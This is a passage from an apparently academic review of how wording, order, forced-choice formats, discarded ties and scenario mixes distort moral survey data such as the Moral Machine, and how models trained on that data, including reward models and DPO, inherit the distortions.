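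Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study of the question, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The 2015 study repeated the test with philosophers from other departments and looked for any kind of expertise that reduced these effects. Philosophers who were already familiar with the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it shifted as much as the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the paired trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

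Asking participants to think more did not reduce order and framing effects either. Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This group took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others, and the researchers said they were surprised that the effects were no smaller.

The evidence that order also changes people's general principles is less clear. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel (2012) recounts in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that, in the first study, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the researchers ordered two sets of cases so that both favored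 the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. The 2015 study did not reproduce the basic result. The corresponding figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance.

Later work suggests that answers to a different type of question may be more stable. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* examined judgments about which features of a case matter morally, rather than verdicts on the case. Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that these judgments did not show framing effects. Freedman and colleagues began their kidney study with a question of this type. But a list of relevant features does not specify how a model should weigh them against each other; the paired choices provide that information.

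### Why answers move

The usual explanation for the disease problem is that wording moves the reference point from which people count gains and losses. "200 people will be saved" invites them to start from 800 deaths and count survivors, while "600 people will die" invites them to start from 800 living people and count deaths. If each additional life then adds a little less to the total than the one before, people will play safe with gains and gamble with losses. For illustration, let the felt value of a number of lives be its square root:

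- **People saved:** the certain option is worth √200 = 14.1, and the gamble is worth ¼ × √800 = 7.1.
- **Deaths:** the certain option costs √600 = 24.5, and the gamble costs ¾ × √800 = 21.2.

The certain option wins in the first description and the gamble wins in the second, although the programs have not changed.

Some critics doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's proposal that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, switching programs is a reasonable response to different information. They reply that the same words should then have had the same effect whether they came first or second. Instead, when participants saw a second problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved toward the answers people gave to the first wording, as if the first problem had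 served as an anchor. Even if Mandel is right about some surveys, the problem for a model remains, because its training data may record 200 survivors out of 600 but not that respondents imagined there could be more.

The reference-point explanation fits the trolley cases less well, because they don't involve gambles. A "save" wording may draw attention to the five people, and a "kill" wording to the one.

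Wiegmann and colleagues offer two possible explanations for how earlier cases affect later ratings. The first is that people may feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects Push may settle on a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out diverting the train, while someone who starts by accepting the switch has no such principle to apply to later cases. The second is that Push may provoke a strong emotional reaction that keeps its own rating stable and affects ratings of the milder cases that follow. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

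Another mechanism, satisficing, has little to do with morality. Respondents who want to finish quickly may accept the first answer that seems good enough, which would favour whichever option comes first on the page. This effect would presumably weaken when people slow down. Satisficing is a plausible source of position effects in long surveys, but it does not explain Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, because doubling the response time did not change them.

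### Do most people's answers stay the same?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that such effects undermine the reliability of moral intuitions less than they seem to. Across 30 statistically significant effects of wording, order and context, the share of people giving a particular answer differed between versions by about 20 percentage points on average. She concludes that even for judgments open to these effects, about 80% of people would have given the same answer under the other version.

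Demaree-Cotton also expects everyday moral judgments to be steadier than this, though she notes that this still needs testing. Research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects where people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake, whereas the trolley experiments use strange situations with no obvious answer. If she is right, simple entries in the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as "helping a friend", are probably less prone to framing effects than the Moral Machine's dilemmas or the borderline prompts that Li and colleagues chose for PluriHarms.

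McDonald and colleagues object to the 80% figure because a difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their answer. If 60 people in 100 approve under one wording and 40 under the other, 20 may have moved from approval to disapproval. But 40 may have moved that way and 20 the other way, in which case 60 people changed their answer. So 80% is the most that could have stayed the same.

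The predictions of a model trained on pooled answers depend on the share of people who choose each option, so the same change in that share has the same effect whether 20 people changed their answers or 60. The model learns log-odds of +0.4 at 60% support and −0.4 at 40%. A system that acts on the more likely answer would therefore take opposite actions in the two cases, even if 80% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

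The majority answer changes between the two versions in nine of Demaree-Cotton's 30 effects. Three of the nine come from the small Göttingen experiment. Another comes from a study that changed the person acting from "Jim" to "you", which she regards as a genuine moral difference. The other 21 effects would change how strongly a model predicts the leading answer, but not which answer leads. The 30 effects exclude comparisons where researchers found no significant effect, so nine in 30 is not the rate for moral questions in general.

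A model of one person has different needs. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each Moral Machine visitor, and projects that personalise chatbots also rely on individual answers. For them it matters whether everyone is slightly suggestible or a minority is highly so. Most experiments cannot show this, McDonald and colleagues point out, because each participant sees only one wording. (Asking the same person repeatedly has difficulties of its own.)

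There is also the question of what happens when several design features act at once, since any survey has a fixed wording, a sequence and a layout. If three features each had an independent 20% chance of determining an answer, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Demaree-Cotton raises this objection and replies that nobody had yet studied how such effects combine. They may partly overlap or cancel each other out.

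### The Moral Machine's own checks

Awad and colleagues knew about several of these risks and built tests for some of them into the site. A short animation between dilemmas was meant to let users clear their minds. Because the order of the dilemmas varied, Awad and colleagues could compute each AMCE 13 times, once for each position in the sequence. The estimates were very similar across positions, and the small differences did not change the direction of any preference, as with the two sides of the screen.

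This is good evidence against fatigue, boredom and a general drift in people's answers. It also limits how much earlier dilemmas can have mattered on average, because the first dilemma has no predecessor within its session. But each estimate averages over whatever came before. If some dilemmas make users more willing to favour the young in the next one and others make them less willing, the two influences could cancel in the average while still affecting individual answers. To check for this, researchers would have to sort the answers by the preceding dilemma. Awad and colleagues describe their checks of order and position as partial tests.

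Serious carry-over of the Göttingen type seems unlikely in the Moral Machine. The Göttingen experiment needed a case that most people firmly rejected, followed by cases that resembled it more and more closely. The Moral Machine has no equivalent of Push, and a random sequence rarely produces that gradual progression. A user's 13 answers may still depend on the order of the cases, but the order differs from person to person, so these effects are less likely to add up in a model trained on many users' answers.

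The checks on presentation are harder to interpret. Effects were larger among users who opened the text description, but this may partly reflect who chose to open it. Phone users saw smaller figures than desktop users, and some of their AMCEs differed slightly, though never in direction. Users were not randomly assigned to devices, so the display may not have caused these differences. The optional questionnaire about users' backgrounds always came after the dilemmas, so the dilemmas could have influenced the answers. Awad and colleagues thought this unlikely, but more likely for political and religious views than for age or income.

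None of the checks concerns wording, because every user saw the same basic question, "What should the self-driving car do?" That question does not mention morality, and Demaree-Cotton suspects that general questions about what someone should do are more open to framing than explicitly moral ones. The pictures also frame the choice as one between two sets of deaths, because skulls mark the characters who will die in each outcome. The published results describe these choices as "sparing" the characters who survive, but no randomly chosen group saw a version that marked the survivors instead.

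The site's preference for letting the car stay on course is the most vulnerable to wording effects. It is weak, with log-odds of about 0.12, and Petrinovich and O'Neill's "save" wording made people more willing to intervene. A wording effect of 0.2, half the corrected average gap, would be enough to reverse it. The preference for sparing the young has log-odds of about 1.07 and would remain even if the effect were as large as the uncorrected estimate. This is only a projection from other experiments, since most of the pooled studies used gambles with lives rather than car dilemmas.

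The summary that users saw after each session could also have changed their later answers. In the analysis of first complete sessions only, the preferences had the same direction and similar size. This supports the published averages but does not measure the summary's effect on the people who saw it. Measuring that effect would have required withholding the summary from a random group and comparing their second sessions with everyone else's. Users made about 17 decisions on average, only four more than a single session contains, which limits how much later answers can have influenced the pooled data. That limit does not apply to a model of an individual who played many sessions, most of them after seeing how other people had answered.

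## What does a forced choice between two options hide?

A forced choice removes some of the possible answers, unlike rewording or reordering a question. A visitor to the Moral Machine may think that a car should ignore whether pedestrians are men or women, but the site has no button for that view and records a vote for one group or the other. In March 2020, *Nature* published a test of how much this matters and a reply from the site's creators.

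### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom. They asked how developers should program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each of the Moral Machine's dimensions except humans versus pets. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose a third policy, treating the lives of both groups equally.

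A forced choice between two options can hide a preference for equal treatment. When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

Bigman and Gray describe their two-option results as a close match to the Moral Machine's. For gender, the results agree more in direction than in size. The Moral Machine's AMCE for gender is 0.12, which means users spared the female characters about 56 times in 100, compared with 88 in Bigman and Gray's survey. Moral Machine users could also base their choice on other factors, such as who was crossing legally, while Bigman and Gray's question offered only gender.

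People might have liked "treat equally" because it was the only option that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the feature being tested. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law.

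Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, give further figures from the supplementary tables. (One table had the results for more and fewer lives the wrong way round, which Bigman confirmed to them.)

| Question | Two options | Third option: "treat equally" | Third option: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal |
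| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% equal, 22.2% save children | 61.1% equal, 38.8% save children |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% equal, 60.0% save more | 17.9% equal, 81.6% save more |

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. This was also a forced choice, and it bundled age, gender and status together, so a person who wanted cars to protect children but ignore social status could not express that preference.

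### The reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, and that Moral Machine users could not state a preference for equality. But they argued that users could still act on that preference. Every dilemma varies at least two dimensions, so someone who thinks age should not count can decide on other grounds. If millions of people had done this, the measured preference for the young would have disappeared.

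This argument works better for gender than for age. If 12% of visitors always spared women and the other 88% ignored gender, the AMCE would be 0.12, so the site's result is compatible with most people being indifferent to gender. It is equally compatible with everyone leaning slightly toward women. The AMCE for age is 0.49, so fewer people could be indifferent to age.

The reply also criticised the wording of the third option. The word "kill" appears in the first two policies but not in "treat equally", which makes that policy superficially more attractive. The policy could be described just as accurately as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's reworded option falls between the two, and on half the questions it was 16 to 27 percentage points less popular than the original.

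The drop suggests a framing effect, but Bigman and Gray did not randomly assign people to the two wordings. The first study used roughly representative British and American samples from one recruitment site, and the second used a convenience sample of Americans from another, so some of the drop may come from differences between the samples. The wording also does not explain the main result for gender, where 92.6% chose equality even when it was worded less attractively. It matters more for age, where the majority for equality fell from 77.3% to 61.1% and a harsher wording might have eliminated that majority.

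### 585,531 people and nine sliders

Awad and colleagues then reported previously unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with one slider for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant treating both alike. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave 585,531 sets of answers.

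Four preferences that were strong in the dilemmas were also strong on the slider: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over those who were not. For four weak preferences (inaction, pedestrians, fit characters and women), the most common slider position was equality. The two methods clearly differed only on social status, where people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemma choices may reveal an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

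Status and lawfulness both have an AMCE of 0.35 in the dilemma data, so an analyst who saw only the forced choices would give them equal weight. When people were asked directly, using sliders, their answers supported the weight for lawfulness but contradicted the weight for status.

The other eight results are weaker evidence than they look because the sliders did not all start at the midpoint. The software started each one at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices that person had just made. Paulo and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to contradict their earlier decisions. If everyone had stayed close to the starting positions, the sliders would have shown the same pattern of strong and weak preferences as the earlier choices, which is what happened on every dimension except status.

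For each dimension, Awad and colleagues also analysed only the people who had moved its slider, between 190,862 and 581,496 of them. This group still includes visitors who adjusted the slider only a little from its suggested position. The status result shows, however, that the starting position did not determine the answer. To measure its influence, the site would have had to start some visitors' sliders at random positions.

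The two datasets still differ on age. Slider users clearly favoured the young, while most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality under both wordings. The questions, the people and the starting positions all differed, so the exchange does not show which result is closer to what the public wants.

### What "equal" tells a car to do

One difficulty is that "treat equally" does not specify which way to steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose it want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If it always stays on course, the woman dies. If it picks at random, each has an even chance. If it alternates between staying and swerving,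 the outcome depends on what it did last time. None of these rules uses gender, but they can lead to different deaths.

To find out whether the impartial rule used matters to people, the researchers asked 102 participants about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each participant saw every dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67.0% when it was random choice and 61.1% when it was alternation. Averaged over the rules, they chose it 89.5% of the time in the gender dilemma, 73.5% in the status dilemma and 41.2% in the age dilemma.

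So a majority would save the child when the alternative is a specific rule, though most of Bigman and Gray's respondents had chosen equality. The sample was small, and the researchers caution that the different wording makes the age results hard to compare. Some people who chose to stay on course may have objected to swerving rather than to judging by age or status, in which case the 76.1% overstates support for impartiality. But in all three studies, about nine in ten people or more chose to ignore gender when they had that option.

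Paulo and colleagues discuss two experiments from 2021 that also suggest people prefer random choice to deliberate selection. De Freitas and Cikara found that cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group provoke more outrage than cars that choose at random, even among people who favour the group that is spared. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz found a preference for randomised outcomes. But random choice is a less plausible reading of "equal" when the groups differ in size, since a car that picked at random would kill the larger group about half the time. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% chose equal treatment for larger and smaller groups, but it isn't clear how many of them would have accepted that consequence.

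### Where the forced votes go

In Bigman and Gray's results on gender, at least 87% of the people who would rather have treated the sexes equally chose women when they had to choose. This contradicts the common assumption that people who can't decide choose at random when forced, so that their votes cancel out. The estimate assumes that the two random groups held the same views, and that all of the 2.1% who rejected equal treatment would have saved women. At least 85.6 of the 87.7 percentage points for women in the two-option version must then have come from the remaining 97.9%.

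McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested the assumption directly for kidney allocation. They asked Americans recruited online 15 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

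The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%. On each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient, who turned out to be the same one in both groups. They then tried two ways of reconstructing the forced answers from the freer ones:

| Answers counted | Share for the majority patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83.4% |
| Coin flips allowed, then dropped | 88.7% |
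| Coin flips allowed, then split evenly between the patients | 77.3% |

Neither method works, and both differences are statistically significant. If the groups were comparable and the coin option attracted only undecided people, about 71% of the undecided votes must have gone to the majority patient under forced choice. That is above the 50% expected from random choice and below the 89% among people who had decided.

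On one question, 54 of the 60 people in the forced group picked the same patient. Of the 62 people who could also choose a coin flip, 22 picked that patient and 35 chose the coin. McElfresh and colleagues illustrate how such reversals arise with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Across their studies, people forced to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when it was available. When forced to choose, people seem to rely on a difference they would otherwise consider too small to decide who lives.

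A vote of 54 to 6 against the heavier drinker corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. A Bradley-Terry model would represent this as a wide gap between the two patients, even though most people who could decline to rank them did so.

### What a model learns from 87.7%

A model trained on Bigman and Gray's two-option answers about gender would learn to output 0.877 for saving women. A system that always takes the more likely option would save women every time. Among the people who could choose equal treatment, at most 2.1% asked for a policy of always saving women.

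The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 87.7% and the 97.9% show how the format changes the answers of similar groups. They do not show that any individual changed their mind, because they come from different people. Nobody appears to have trained a model on both versions of this survey, so the rest is a calculation for a question in which gender is the only difference. In a full Moral Machine dilemma, other features would usually outweigh gender. But when nothing else separates the groups, even a small weight on gender determines the choice of a system that picks the option with the highest average score, such as the one by Noothigattu and colleagues.

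Such a rule could also be illegal. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which Paulo and colleagues quote, prohibits a car's accident-avoidance system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the pooled answers might have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars on the road that discriminate by race. A forced choice produces a weight for whatever feature the designers vary, whether or not respondents think that feature should count.

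Language models also tend to take one side where people are divided. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models more than 2,200 everyday social dilemmas and asked ten people which of two actions they preferred in each. Where the people split evenly, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. The instructions told the models to recommend a single action, so the test measures how consistently they take a side and can't establish whether they would express doubt if allowed to. The study did not trace the pattern to forced choices in the training data.

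### How training discards ties

Adding a third option to the survey does not help if answers choosing it are discarded before training. The usual −ln P penalty for a reward model requires a winner, so it cannot be applied to a tie. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) let annotators mark two chatbot answers as "equal", but for this reason they removed every pair with that label before training their reward model.

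Other developers remove close pairs on purpose. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who kept pairs in which one response was better or significantly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what a good response looks like, but in a moral dataset, the judgments that two options are equal may be the main finding.

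When Bigman and Gray offered three options in their question about age, 22.2% of people saved children, 0.5% saved elderly people and 77.3% chose equal treatment. If a developer drops the last group from the training data, children get 97.8% of the remaining votes, slightly more than the 96.1% they got in the forced choice. The developer would then end up with a more extreme model despite having collected people's objections to the question.

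A standard reward model can use ties if the developer labels each one 0.5, which counts as half a vote for each side and brings the two scores closer together. For the age question, the learned share for children would be 60.9%. The model would be much less confident, but a system that acts on the more likely option would still save the child every time.

*RENEW* (2026) compared these two treatments of ties in models trained to predict what happens in mazes and puzzle games. Including ties with a label of 0.5 made little consistent difference compared with leaving them out. A tie in those games meant that two predictions were equally accurate, so the result may not carry over to moral surveys, where an "equal" answer can be an objection to the comparison itself.

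### Models with room for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties more than fifty years ago. In the version that Roger Davidson published in 1970, options a and b again have strengths A and B, and a new number ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are:

P(a chosen over b) = A / (A + B + 2ν√(AB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(AB) / (A + B + 2ν√(AB))

If ν is 0, ties never happen and the first formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If ν is 1, two equally strong options tie half the time. Ties become rarer as the strengths move apart.

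In the age question, for example, if the strength of elderly people is set to 1, the strength of children is 22.2 / 0.5 = 44.4, and a ν of about 11.6 reproduces all three shares. A system that takes the most likely outcome would now select "equal", so its developers would have to add a rule for that case, such as staying on course or choosing at random.

An older version, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, starts from the idea that people cannot detect very small differences. It subtracts a threshold α from the score difference d:

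P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

The probability of choosing b has the same form with −d in place of d, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. This model also fits the age answers exactly, with a threshold of 3.3. But it gives a score difference of 2.0 between children and elderly people, while Davidson's model gives 3.8 (the logarithm of 44.4). We can't tell from one question which difference is right, so the weight that a model gives to age depends partly on the formula its developers choose.

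Chen and colleagues built both formulas into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their translation experiments, a tied pair was two translations of the same sentence with nearly identical quality scores. A model trained with ordinary DPO on only the clear pairs usually gave one translation in a tied pair a probability of winning close to 1. When the Rao-Kupper rule was used to classify new pairs, this model correctly identified 33% of ties and 87% of clear preferences, compared with 72% and 75% for a model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula on both types of pair. Translations got worse when tied pairs were added to ordinary DPO with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, but not when they were added using the new formulas.

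Both formulas treat a tie as a sign that two options are close in value. McElfresh and colleagues considered other reasons for indecision. People may find both options too bad to choose, or both too good to reject. They may also see that each option is better in some respect. The researchers wrote a separate model for each reason. In all of them, every possible response has a score S, and its probability is

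P(response) = exp(S of that response) / sum of exp(S) over all three responses

The simplest model covers indecision between similar options. The score for choosing patient a is the value of a minus the value of b, the score for choosing b is the negative of that difference, and the score for flipping a coin is a fixed number λ. Suppose λ is 1 and a is worth 0.5 more than b. The person then chooses a 33% of the time, b 12% of the time and the coin 55% of the time. If a is worth 2 more than b, they choose a 72% of the time, b 1% and the coin 27%. In the model for people who dislike both options, the coin's score is again fixed, but each patient's score is that patient's own value. Two very poor options therefore lead to indecision even if one is clearly better.

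The same approach can describe people who have no coin option. McElfresh and colleagues assume that a person who would have chosen the coin either reconsiders until they prefer one patient or picks at random. In the first example above, someone who always reconsiders would choose patient a 73% of the time, and someone who always picks at random would choose a 60% of the time. A forced-choice survey would therefore record different strengths of preference for two people with identical values.

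To test the models, the researchers collected 40 decisions from each of 264 people, half of whom had the coin option. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the model based on similar options fit best for 27%, and the one based on two attractive options for 21%. A small neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, fit best for 28%. The standard model, in which value differences alone determine the choice, fit best for 5%. No single explanation of indecision fits everyone, so a dataset that records only "equal" leaves out why people chose it.

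Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used these data to test whether language models can learn indecision. They first gave several commercial and open models kidney dilemmas with a coin option, and the models chose the coin far less often than people did. Then they fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 of the human decisions, using either the forced-choice answers or those with the coin option. None of the four expressed indecision before training on the coin-option data, but afterwards they did in a substantial share of their answers.

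More than 60% of the language models' coin flips were on questions where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. This may be partly because people differ in what makes them hesitate, and the training pooled answers from 132 people. The best language model predicted 65.8% of the held-out answers, while a simple neural network and a decision tree trained on the same data reached 66.6% and 64.4%.

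## How does the choice of scenarios shape the result?

Designers of a moral survey choose both the cases people judge and the answers they can give. An AMCE is an average over those cases, so changing the mix can change the AMCE even if people's views stay the same.

In the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, the younger group's probability of survival was 0.49 higher than the older group's. Awad and colleagues also looked at characters who stood alone on one side of a fully random dilemma, and found that a girl's probability of survival was only 0.15 higher than an adult's. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 0.49 also covers elderly characters, but much of the gap probably comes from who was on the other side. In an age dilemma the two groups differ only in age, while a lone girl in a random dilemma may face five people, and many users will save the five. For the same reason, a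 lone cat's probability of survival was only 0.16 lower than a lone adult's, although the preference for humans over pets was one of the strongest on the site.

### How the site built its dilemmas

The site's scenario generator follows a fixed rule for each of its six character dimensions. For gender, it picks one to five female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side, such as a female doctor and a girl against a male doctor and a boy. For age, it sets children against adults, adults against elderly people, or children against elderly people. The 0.49 figure for age averages over all three contrasts, so the "young" group may consist of middle-aged men.

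In dilemmas about the number of lives, the generator gives both sides the same characters and then adds up to four more to one side. These dilemmas therefore can't show whether users would save two elderly women or one girl. Age and number can conflict only in the random dilemma, which is one in 13.

There is no neutral way to divide a session among the six dimensions, though giving each one two dilemmas looks even-handed. According to Awad and colleagues, the six recipes allow 1,421,927 different dilemmas, not counting variations in the car's path, passengers and traffic signals. About 82% of these concern the number of lives and 0.03% concern age. If the site had drawn evenly from the full list, users would almost never have seen an age dilemma.

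The division matters most for preferences that the site measures across all six dimensions, such as the one for letting the car stay on course. When users must choose between sparing people and sparing pets, few will base their choice on the car's direction. A survey with fewer such dilemmas would probably have shown a larger effect of inaction.

### Men against women, every time

For most of the project, the scenarios set men only against women, the young only against the old, and the fit only against the large. Awad and colleagues thought this restriction defensible for age, fitness and status, where a label such as "young" can mean the younger of two groups. They considered it unjustified for gender and species, because an accident could easily involve only men or only pets.

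The researchers later added a small proportion of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They expected giving these dilemmas equal weight to halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species. They also expected the effects of inaction, legality and being a passenger or pedestrian to rise, and the effect of number to stay the same.

In the published data, users spared about 56% of female groups and 44% of male groups, a difference of 0.12. If half the gender dilemmas had the same gender on both sides, the shares would be 53% and 47%, which halves the difference to 0.06. When two groups of women face each other, exactly one survives, so users spare 50% of the female groups whatever they think. Inaction and legality would gain influence because users could no longer decide by the type of character in these dilemmas.

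This would change the order of the published preferences. The age effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, below the lawfulness effect, which is already 0.35 and would rise. The status effect, now level with lawfulness, would fall by at least half. Awad and colleagues argued that such a comparison would be unfair because they measured lawfulness only in dilemmas where one group crossed legally and the other did not. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend partly on a rule about how groups are paired.

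This problem affects a model trained on individual answers less. Two all-female groups do not differ in gender, so a dilemma between them barely changes the weight a Bradley-Terry model gives to gender. The pairing rule matters more when researchers use the AMCEs themselves, for instance as a benchmark for language models.

### Traffic signals and weights

Other restrictions keep the dilemmas plausible. Passengers have no legal status because they aren't crossing the road. Some pedestrians are jaywalkers, so comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would mix the effects of being on foot and breaking the law. Awad and colleagues therefore measured the preference between passengers and pedestrians only in dilemmas without traffic signals, and the preference for lawfulness only in dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. No dilemma pits two groups of passengers against each other, since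 that would require a second car.

The site also showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them. To correct for this, the researchers used inverse-probability weighting, which multiplies each observation by one divided by the probability that the design would produce that kind of case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of groups have no signal, 20% cross legally and 20% cross illegally, and that the effect of age in these three situations is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The unweighted average is

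0.6 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.54

The weights are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for groups without a signal and 1/0.2 = 5 for the others. Each situation then counts equally, and the average is 0.50.

Awad and colleagues justified the correction by noting that the site's proportions do not reflect reality, but equal proportions do not reflect it either. If 60% of real accidents of this kind involved people crossing illegally and the other two situations made up 20% each, the average would be 0.46, a third result from the same respondents.

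### Reweighting to realistic cases

Political scientists face the same problem when they use conjoint analysis to study voters. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reviewed articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% of those using conjoint analysis made every value of every feature equally likely. They propose averaging over a realistic mix of cases instead. The choice of mix changes a feature's average marginal component effect (AMCE) only if the feature's effect differs between types of case and the survey shows those types in unrealistic proportions.

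The main example used by de la Cuesta and colleagues is an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each saw ten pairs of imaginary political candidates and chose one from each pair. Candidates varied in 13 features, including gender, party and views on abortion. Two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of the 296 real Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues counted. In the original analysis, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of selection by 0.09 percentage points, which is practically zero.

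De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers and used it to simulate the experiment with realistic candidates. In the simulation, being a woman lowered a candidate's support by 1.98 points when the other features were distributed as they are among real Republicans, and raised it by 5.69 points when they were distributed as they are among real Democrats. For presidential candidates, using realistic features barely changed the effect of gender, because that effect hardly depended on the other features.

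Correcting for party alone would not have worked. In a breakdown of the change for Democrats, party accounted for less than a fifth, and many other features each contributed a little of the rest. Researchers who want to reweight a survey therefore need to know a lot about the cases they want it to represent.

Reweighting also costs precision, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the average. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

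effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With the traffic-signal weights above, 100 observations give about as much precision as 77 equally weighted ones. The Moral Machine has enough data to tolerate this loss, but it lacks a realistic mix of scenarios to use as a target for the weights. Awad and colleagues wrote that the frequency of these dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, since drivers who die cannot report one and drivers who survive may not have noticed it. They added that ethical guidelines should not depend on how often the dilemmas occur. That is reasonable for a rule about one specific kind of case, but an AMCE averages over many kinds, so the result depends on how often each occurs.

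### Does a positive AMCE mean that most people agree?

Even with a perfectly realistic mix of scenarios, an AMCE may not show what the majority prefers. Suppose a car must hit either a woman or a man, each of whom may be crossing legally or illegally. Suppose also that 40% of people always save the woman. The other 60% save whoever is crossing legally, and save the man if both or neither are.

| Who is crossing legally? | The 40% save | The 60% save | Share for the woman |
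|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Woman | Man | 40% |
| Neither | Woman | Man | 40% |
| Only the woman | Woman | Woman | 100% |
| Only the man | Woman | Man | 40% |

If all four situations are equally common, the woman survives in 55% of choices and the man in 45%, so the AMCE favours women by 0.10. Yet 60% of the population would save the man when the law doesn't distinguish between them, and a majority saves him in three of the four situations. The AMCE takes the minority's sign because the minority always chooses by gender, while the majority cares more about the law and often saves the woman for that reason.

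The AMCE also depends on the mix of scenarios. It would be −0.20 if the survey showed only the first two situations and +0.40 if it showed only the last two.

In 2022, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik proved that when all combinations of features are equally likely, an average marginal component effect (AMCE) is proportional to a difference in Borda scores, which count how many rival options each option beats. The AMCE for a feature can therefore be positive even when a majority prefers the opposite. They concluded that the measure is of little use for answering many of the questions political scientists ask.

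The three researchers who introduced the AMCE and a colleague replied in 2023, accepting the mathematics but defending the measure's usefulness. They argued that in an election, an AMCE gives the average effect of a feature on a candidate's vote share, and that strength of preference ought to count. For example, most people might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but this would hardly affect any real election because voters care more about other things. They also pointed out that a typical conjoint survey collects too few answers from each person to estimate how many people prefer a given feature.

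This defence is convincing for elections, where researchers want to predict the vote share. It is weaker for self-driving cars, because a car faces one dilemma at a time. The average share of people who would save women across many other dilemmas does not show what most people want in that one. Policymakers who read the 0.10 in the example as public support for protecting women would be wrong about 60% of the public.

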